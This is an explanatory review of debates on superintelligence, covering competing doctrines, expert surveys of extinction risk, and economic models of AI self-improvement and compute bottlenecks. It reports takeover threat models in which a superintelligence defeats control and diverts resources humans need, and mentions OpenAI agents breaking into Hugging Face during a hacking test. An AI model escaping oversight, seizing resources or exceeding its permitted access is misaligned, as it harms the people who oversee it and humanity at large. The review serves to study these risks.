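# Competing views of superintelligence: loss of control, AI races and the limits of AI capability

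## What superintelligence means and the main positions on it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability in almost every domain, including that of large groups of experts. Nobody has built one, but some of the largest AI companies are trying to. People who study superintelligence disagree about whether the companies can succeed, whether anyone could control the result, and whether racing to build it first makes a bad outcome more likely. The worry predates the AI industry. Veiga (2026) recalls in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans.

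Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs that contain billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train such a system rather than write out what it should do. Training means repeatedly adjusting the numbers until the system does well on enormous amounts of text and on practice tasks. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a system, or the hardware that supplies it. An AI agent is a system that works through a task in many steps on its own, for instance by writing and running programs, instead of only answering a question. Alignment means making a system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Developers cannot write these goals directly into the system, because training shapes its behaviour only indirectly.

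### Where the bar lies

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the first well-known definition of superintelligence in 1965, describing an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design still better ones, in what he called an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide audience, defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His definition doesn't specify how much "greatly" is or, unlike Good's, which humans the intellect must exceed.

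*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), defines superintelligence more exactly. It uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts (roughly a whole research field or a large corporation) who spend ten years on a single problem, and to finish perhaps ten times sooner. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because with better tools they could first build a superintelligence and then let it solve the problem.

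The definition also requires breadth. AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person can, but neither can do much else, so Genewein and colleagues exclude both. They model "general" on the Legg-Hutter score, which two of the co-authors devised. The score is an agent's average performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose, with more weight on simpler tasks. Nobody can calculate it exactly, but they use it to show that AGI and superintelligence are regions on one continuous scale. A system that matches human experts at everything, but does not beat them, would fall somewhere between the two. A single superintelligence might also consist of millions of copies working in parallel, which makes the comparison with a corporation less strange than it looks.

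Some disagreement about superintelligence is really about how capable a machine must be to qualify. An engineer who expects superintelligence in three years may be using Good's definition, while a sceptic who denies this may be using DeepMind's.

### Four questions and three doctrines

Most of the disagreement is real, though, and concerns four questions. Can anyone build superintelligence, and soon? Could people keep control of it? Would the first to build it dominate everyone else? Will technical limits, such as too few chips, too little electricity or the shortcomings of present methods, stop progress before anyone builds it?

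Amadori, Behrens and colleagues sort experts' published statements into three sets of answers in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

Those who hold the dominance doctrine expect superintelligence within years and expect its operators to control it. They argue that the first to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all others with little damage to itself. Once AI systems do most AI research, even a small lead would keep growing, and rivals could no longer catch up. The leader would then use the same systems to develop weapons, such as missile defences that undo nuclear deterrence or cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*,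 is the clearest example of someone with this view.

People who hold the extinction doctrine agree with nearly all of this, including the pace and the power, but disagree about control. They think developers will build superintelligence before they know how to align it, and that a system far better than people at planning would defeat any attempt to control it. Almost any goal takes energy and materials, so the system would eventually divert what humans need to live. Amadori and colleagues place Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, in this group, along with the computer scientists Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The label is a little loose, because it also covers futures in which people survive without power over their own affairs.

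Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over many human tasks, perhaps nearly all, but states and economies continue in recognisable form, without world conquest or human extinction. The paper's main example of someone with this view is Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, the investor Marc Andreessen, and writers who see AI as a "normal technology" like electricity hold similar views.

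Two of the four authors work at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and the other two work at Conjecture, a London AI company close to that campaign. Their affiliations show somewhat in how they classify the positions. The dominance and extinction doctrines are specific theories, while the replacement doctrine covers everyone who expects neither outcome. It includes LeCun because he doubts that present methods lead to superintelligence. It includes Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic for nearly the opposite reason, since their optimistic essays predict dramatic progress within a few years.

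Amodei appears under all three headings. The paper draws on his case for keeping democracies ahead of China, his estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe, and his essay about a prosperous future. Amadori and colleagues concede that many experts hedge across the doctrines, and the scheme works better for sorting arguments than for sorting people. The computer scientist Cal Newport also does not fit well under any of the headings. His *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have no idea how to make a superintelligence and are "many, many key technical innovations away". He still wants outside intervention against both companies, because he thinks their belief in the race makes them reckless. His example is the July 2026 episode in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face during a hacking test.

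### What the surveys found

The newest large survey of expert opinion is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025. It has over 300 experts, 60 "superforecasters" (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports their answers from April and May 2026. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. If AGI comes at all, the median expert put the chance of it coming before 2039 at 25% and by 2050 at 50%.

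The definition of AGI in that question is much more demanding than DeepMind's. The system must be on sale, must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The panel would expect AGI as DeepMind defines it to arrive earlier, presumably much earlier.

A month later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' median forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical work.

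| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

So the typical expert's view of the danger depends heavily on how fast they expect AI to advance, and the panel's forecasts of that speed have been cautious. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's first forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying about imminent superintelligence. Recent progress has cast doubt on that caution. In spring 2026 the median expert guessed that by the end of the year the best AI model would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours.

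Surveys of working AI researchers cover more people but use blunter questions. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) wrote to 99,516 people who had published AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 replies. When asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, and another 4% named alignment and control. 87% thought AI's benefits at least equalled its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI more as a normal technology than as a potential superintelligence.

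The question doesn't support a conclusion that strong. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and fraud is almost certain can reasonably name fraud as the bigger worry.

The most quoted figure comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Researchers who got one version of the question were asked for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. The researchers surveyed were also hopeful about the long-run effect of machines that outdo people at every task. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists a median probability of 10% for an "extremely good"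 effect and 5% for an "extremely bad" one.

Critics objected to the survey's framing and suspected that its sample was biased. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined to take part. He objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them start "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". AI Impacts, which ran the survey, answers both criticisms in its *FAQ*. The invitation did not mention risk, 15% of the people invited took part, and several wordings of the extinction question all produced medians of 5% or 10%. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the result was not created by people already preoccupied with the risk. It is unclear, however, how much weight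 estimates from people who have hardly considered the matter deserve.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite a poll of 475 AAAI members, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Even so, opinion on policy may be moving towards caution. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable ("frontier") systems.

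### The warnings of September 2026

By then the argument had spread beyond specialists. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It warns of "a real risk" that capabilities will advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems.

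Then, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also said that executives and senior researchers privately fear extinction but use milder words with the press. One post in his thread drew 24 million views within days, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which collects similar warnings that staff at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published in response.

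Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, did not contradict him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company was "trying its best", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Within the week, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and President Trump played down the need for government checks.

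The episode supplied little new technical evidence, but it made it hard to maintain that fear of extinction is a marketing device or a concern only of outsiders. It also drew in people with no stake in the industry. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had long worried more about climate change. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he does not know how worried he ought to be. He admits that his old objections were the first that come to mind and have had published answers for years, though he does not claim that those answers settle the matter.

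### What a probability of doom can show

People in the field call such an estimate "p(doom)". Yudkowsky's is above 95% and LeCun's is zero. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026).

These figures measure different things. Hubinger's is for the death of everyone within ten years. Irving's is also for the death of everyone, but with no date, though he thinks the next two to ten years will decide it. Amodei's 10–25% includes deliberate misuse by people. The 10% in the expert panel's table is for the death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, assuming rapid progress. Comparing these figures on a chart, as newspapers often do, is close to meaningless. Shendruk (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, arguing that no data support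 such a number and that the percentage sign makes a guess look authoritative.

Estimates of the risk also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question as the 2023 survey to people who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject at Harvard. Their median estimate before the talk was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. Alignment researchers are similarly self-selected, since people who think the danger is negligible seldom make a career of studying it, but they also know the systems better than most of their critics.

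Forecasting records have so far not helped to decide between the camps. In one project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried experts put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. In a separate tournament that began in 2022, experts and superforecasters also forecast nearer events. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 of those questions that had come due by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

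These estimates are evidence only that many informed people, including some who build these systems, do not regard the danger as negligible. AI Impacts claims no more than that for its own survey and sees little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable. Irving is similarly cautious about his 50% figure. He writes that he is "not claiming precision" and uses the number to convey that several of the most basic disputes about AI are still open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course.

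## How AI that improves AI could produce runaway growth

The expert panel put the risk of catastrophe five to twelve times higher when its members assumed rapid rather than slow AI progress. The best-known reason to expect very rapid progress is I. J. Good's argument that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes explicit a step that Good left out: the first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. But repetition alone doesn't produce an explosion. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third 5% better than the second, the fourth 2.5% better than the third, and the gains keep halving. Every machine builds a better one, but none is ever 22% better than the first. Whether there is an explosion depends on how the gains change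 from one machine to the next, which Good's argument doesn't establish.

Researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement. The word "self" is used loosely, since the AI usually helps to build a successor rather than altering itself, and people may still do most of the work.

### Once round the loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the loop would work in an AI company's research and development (R&D). Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The company first uses some of its chips to run AI systems as researchers. These systems propose changes to the training method, write the code, test it on small models and keep what works. The company then uses the improved method to build a successor, which either does better research or does the same research with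 less computing power. It runs the successor on the same chips and repeats the process. The improved system can start work almost at once because software needs no new factories, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture.

The AI workforce could be very large. OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and on one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues say this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, but even two million would far outnumber the thousands of researchers at the leading companies. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would cost about as much to run as today's models. Even if that is true, 20 million researchers might not find enough useful work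 to do.

Their work could improve the next AI in several ways. The most obvious is better code and designs, from training methods to chip layouts. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, has found faster ways to multiply matrices, an operation neural networks perform constantly. Genewein and colleagues compare such improvements to genetic evolution, except that AI systems can edit their own "genes" quickly and precisely.

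AI can also produce better training data for its successors. The classic example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi without any change to its design. It searched ahead to find better moves than its neural network would have chosen without search, trained the network on those moves, and then repeated the process with the improved network. Similarly, a language model can reason at length about a problem, and a later model can train on the successful answers.

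Genewein and colleagues' other mechanism is division of labour. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food, no matter how good his library was. A group of AI agents might specialise, save resources, and use what they save to run more agents and specialise further. This mechanism has less evidence behind it than the others. Today's groups of agents mostly gain from working in parallel, and their specialisation is often superficial.

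All these methods require a reliable way to tell a better system from a worse one. A computer can check a proof or time a program in seconds, but testing a new idea in biology may take months in a laboratory. Genewein and colleagues warn that self-improvement could stall or make systems worse if evaluation methods don't keep up.

### The growth equation

The standard model reduces all this to one number, A, for how good AI is, and one equation for how fast A grows:

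dA/dt = k·A^r

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r measures how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so growth is exponential. If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, so growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, so growth is faster than exponential. The table starts from A = 1 with k = 1 per year.

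| r | A after 1 year | A after 1.9 years | A after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 5.7 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | about 22,000 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | none: infinite after 2 years |

The three cases look fairly similar after one year, but after two years one of them has no finite value. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and the curve leading to it is a hyperbola.

The value of r comes from the economics of ideas. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed this equation for how research produces technology:

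dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. Two teams may make the same discovery, and large projects need more coordination, so doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for this. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find once people have found the easy ones. With a fixed number of human researchers, β keeps growth slower than exponential.

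AI changes this because A then helps to determine L. Suppose that AI does all the research, that C is the amount of compute available to run it, and that A measures how much research each unit of compute yields. The number of researchers is then L = C·A. Putting that into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, δ·C^λ is the constant k. The remaining factor is A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β, so growth is faster than exponential exactly when λ is larger than β.

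For example, if λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, doubling A gives the company twice as many AI researchers, which speeds up research by a factor of 1.74 (2^0.8). New ideas also become harder to find, which slows research by a factor of 1.41 (2^0.5). The percentage growth rate therefore rises by about 23% with each doubling. If λ were 0.5 and β were 0.8, it would instead fall by about 19% with each doubling.

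The derivation ignores the compute that researchers need for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that the condition for runaway growth becomes much harder to meet if extra researchers are a poor substitute for that compute.

Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes growth will actually become infinite, since something the equation omits, such as a physical limit, would slow it first. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives an example of such a model failing. World population had been growing faster and faster, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026. The United Nations now expects population to level off.

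The growth equation could hold through a lot of progress before it fails. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes, without a measurement, that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI takes over AI research and before it reaches its limits. At the recent pace of about one factor of ten a year, that is 6 to 16 years of progress.

### Generation time

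Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, although in the standard equation any faster-than-exponential growth does reach it. The time A takes to rise by a small step equals the size of the step divided by the speed at which A is growing at that point. If the times for all the steps from here to infinity add up to a finite total, that total is the time until the singularity. For dA/dt = A^1.5, starting from A = 1, the total is exactly two years.

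For dA/dt = A·log A, the total time A takes to grow has no limit, so A never becomes infinite in a finite time, but it still outgrows every exponential. Starting from A = 2, with time in years and natural logarithms, A reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. Growth could take this form if AI researchers picked up ideas from one another, so that each became a little more productive as their number rose. Ord admits that the conditions are narrow and that growth could easily fall below this rate if researchers crowded one another or ideas became harder to find.

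Ord's more important point is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas AI companies build one system and then the next. He calls the time for one turn of the loop the generation time. If it can never fall below a month, only a finite number of turns fit before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount, however large, so A is finite on every date. A singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many turns fit into a finite period.

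The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop of that kind in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles in 2 years and AI programs take over the research behind the doublings. After the first doubling the programs run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year, the one after that 6 months, and so on. These times add up to 4 years, so infinitely many doublings would happen within 4 years. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than 6 months. The first three still take 3.5 years, but from then on speed quadruples every year, which is very fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

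An AI can already rewrite the software around it, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds. Ord expects this loop to run out of improvements soon because the model itself stays the same. Improving pretraining takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. Ord considers it highly unlikely that the time between generations can get arbitrarily close to zero.

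In the scenario he finds plausible, progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth is faster than exponential for a while. Once the generation time stops falling, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate driven by machines, and finally levels off near some ceiling.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also finds that the length of the cycle limits the speed of growth. His model has a reproduction number, like that of an infectious disease. It is the extra research productivity that a small improvement feeds back into the loop, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, small gains grow from one cycle to the next. If it is 2, a gain can at most double per cycle, however many chips and researchers the company adds.

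Burtsev's model also implies that progress charts are poor evidence of self-amplification, because a company with a reproduction number below 1 can still advance quickly by spending more. The number can also rise above 1 some time before anyone sees an acceleration, and it may later fall below 1 again as a method nears its limits.

AI that improves itself could be dangerous even without a singularity. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the progress curve, a decade's worth of progress would happen every year.

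### Efficiency, intelligence and the choice of scale

In the derivation of r, A stands for efficiency. When A doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers, but each is no more intelligent than before. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on raising their own intelligence. They would presumably do so whenever that was more effective.

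That reasoning assumes that AI can already do every part of the job. Tadepalli (2026) drops this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He objects that the standard model assumes quantity can substitute for quality, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

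In Tadepalli's model, AI can do only some research tasks, and people do the rest. If AI becomes more efficient but can't take on new tasks, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If it takes on new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work. Runaway growth therefore needs both kinds of progress, and the slower one determines the outcome.

A model of intelligence itself would need a scale to measure it on, and there is no agreed scale. The same progress can correctly be described as linear or exponential, depending on the scale. For example, the Elo ratings of chess programs have risen in a roughly straight line over the years. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which a player twice as strong as an opponent has two-to-one odds of winning. On that measure, the same programs have improved exponentially.

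Taking logarithms can turn exponential growth into a straight line, but it can't remove a singularity, because the logarithm of an infinite quantity is also infinite. Other changes of scale can remove one. Suppose an AI makes fewer and fewer mistakes until one day it makes none. The average time between its mistakes then becomes infinite, but its success rate only reaches 100%.

Ord thinks METR's widely used time horizon has the same problem. It measures the length of task that an AI can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but not infinite intelligence, or even that the AI matched people at everything else.

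### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is one of the most thorough critics of the intelligence explosion. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes the claim that a long period of accelerating growth would follow, ending with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The philosopher David Chalmers, who defends the idea, imagines a machine at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Thorstad says that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its leading defenders haven't supplied it.

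Chalmers fills the gap in Good's argument by assuming that each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He cites Alan Turing, whose fairly small advantage over the average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

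Nick Bostrom's model has a similar weakness. He assumes that the effort going into AI rises in step with its intelligence, and that further improvement gets easier at the same rate. Together these make r equal to 2, and in his example intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. He bases the second assumption on past progress in computing, where he takes capacity to have doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But Thorstad cites a finding that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept its pace only by adding labour and capital.

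Both criticisms succeed, and Ord's mathematics strengthens the first. Whether growth ends in a singularity depends on the whole curve, so measurements over a limited period can't confirm one, and a sceptic can't rule one out from a few years of slow progress.

Thorstad's own case begins with the fact that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the difficulty lies in the subject, not the researcher. This is probably right, but it isn't enough to defeat the argument for runaway growth, because Jones's equation already includes the effect as β. Semiconductors kept improving because research effort grew faster than research productivity fell. AI systems might be able to sustain that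 growth in effort for much longer than humans can.

He also argues that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth can't go any faster, the whole process is only ten times faster. This is correct if the tenth is fixed, but the limit keeps rising if AI keeps taking over more of the remaining work. Tadepalli estimates that every doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. His estimate assumes a particular split of research time between short and long tasks, and Chan and colleagues concede that there are no good data on which tasks will resist automation.

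Physical limits on chips and energy, which Thorstad raises as well, matter more for how far growth can go than for whether it begins.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Ord's point about Elo is a good reply for chess and Go, since the gains are linear only on a logarithmic scale. But it doesn't show that intelligence is growing exponentially. Defenders still need to answer Thorstad's question about what they are measuring and why more of it would give a machine such extraordinary powers. Models of efficiency avoid this question by counting researchers, but then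 they are no longer models of intelligence.

Chan and colleagues can concede much of this, because their argument needs a much weaker claim than the hypothesis Thorstad attacks. They define an intelligence explosion as AI making years of progress in months or less. That could happen even if growth stopped long before machines were as far beyond people in intelligence as people are beyond mice.

### Estimates of r

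Whether even the smaller explosion would happen depends on λ and β, which several groups have tried to estimate. Most publish the ratio λ/β, which they also call r. It differs from the exponent 1 + λ − β, but both are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. The ratio is 1 if doubling total research effort makes AI software twice as efficient, and 2 if it makes the software four times as efficient.

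Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used evidence of this kind to argue that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) then made new estimates for several branches of AI. Tadepalli compares these figures with his own and with an earlier estimate by Ege Erdil and colleagues. The ranges come from different methods, so they are only roughly comparable.

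| Estimate by | Based on | Central value of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Forethought | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | several branches of AI | none given | 1–4 |

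Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below 1. Tadepalli's figure covers only efficiency. For the growing share of tasks that AI can do, he gets 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. He also drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the published evidence, and 49% of them produced an explosion. He warns that the 49% is not a probability. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving. None of the fifth of combinations with the slowest improvement led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

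Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if Ho and Whitfill's estimates still held after full automation. The estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress is then ten times faster than today, so what now takes a year takes about five weeks. But by the same calculation, A becomes infinite after about 19 months. That is impossible, so the equation must fail before then, and the tenfold acceleration depends on it holding for the first 17 months.

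The value of λ is also suspicious because it is above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress. The opposite would happen if researchers got in each other's way. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, growth would fall just short of the threshold, although refitting the model with λ fixed at 1 would probably change β as well.

The data are part of the problem. Ho and Whitfill estimate research effort from the number of published papers in each field, but ideas cross between fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique inspired by computer vision research. Chan and colleagues point out that companies were also rapidly adding compute during the years covered, so some of the apparent progress in software may have come from more hardware, which would make the estimates too high. Leaving out improvements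 made after pretraining would have the opposite effect.

The equation may not hold during an intelligence explosion. Economists developed it for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion would multiply that effort many times within a few years. As Ho and Whitfill observe, even infinitely many copies of the AI researcher Alec Radford couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety researchers reviewed earlier estimates and found the evidence inconclusive, but they thought runaway growth was plausible enough to prepare for.

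Ho and Whitfill's most damaging correction is for compute. They estimate that a 1% increase in compute for experiments raises research output by about two-thirds of a percent, so a 1% increase in labour raises it by about a third of a percent. If automation multiplies the number of researchers while compute stays fixed, the effective value of λ/β is a third as large, and all their estimates fall below 1.

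## How scarce computing power and slow experiments could hold back self-improvement

Ho and Whitfill's correction for compute weakens the case for self-improvement so much because AI research requires experiments as well as thinking. Testing an idea for a better training method requires training a model with it, which takes chips and time. A company that suddenly gained a million researchers but no extra chips could test few of their ideas. If the new researchers were AI systems, they would also need some of the chips to run on.

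*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, distinguishes several possible shortages. People could be scarce if AI can do only parts of the research. Compute could be scarce for testing ideas, running the AI researchers, or training the finished model. A company can have plenty of compute for one use and too little for another, so "the compute bottleneck" can refer to different shortages.

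### How well researchers can replace experiments

Extra researchers could still help without extra chips by choosing experiments more carefully, designing smaller ones that answer the same question, or spotting bad ideas before anyone tests them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu reduce much of the dispute to the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how well one input can replace another. If σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If σ is large, either can replace the other almost freely.

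Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula from economics. If compute K and labour L count equally, it is

output = (½K^p + ½L^p)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

In the table, K and L both start at 1, then labour increases while compute stays fixed. The rows for σ = 0 and σ = 1 show the formula's limits as σ approaches those values.

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
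|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | unlimited |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | unlimited |

If σ is below 1, the gain from adding researchers has a limit, however many are added. With σ at 0.5, the first tenfold increase in labour produces most of that gain, and the next hundredfold increase adds almost nothing.

This changes the condition for runaway growth. When σ is above 1, λ must be larger than β, as usual. When σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's share of research must be larger than β. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about a third, which brought their estimates below the threshold. When σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research goes on. But then a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

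### The tasks that AI can't do

Tadepalli applies similar mathematics to a shortage of people. In his model, AI can do a share α (alpha) of research tasks and people must do the rest. Here σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another, and he takes it to be below 1. Even if AI labour is unlimited, research output can't exceed

1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

times what the human researchers would produce alone.

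If AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks, all the people move to the remaining tenth, where each task gets ten times as much human work as before. If σ is 0, the scarcest task limits output, so output can rise to at most ten times its earlier level.

If σ is 0.5, the abundant work on the automated tasks also raises output. Output is then 1 divided by the average of 1/w across all tasks, where w is the amount of work on a task. The automated tasks get unlimited work, so their 1/w is zero. For the remaining tenth of the tasks, 1/w is 1/10. The average is therefore 1/100, and output is capped at 100.

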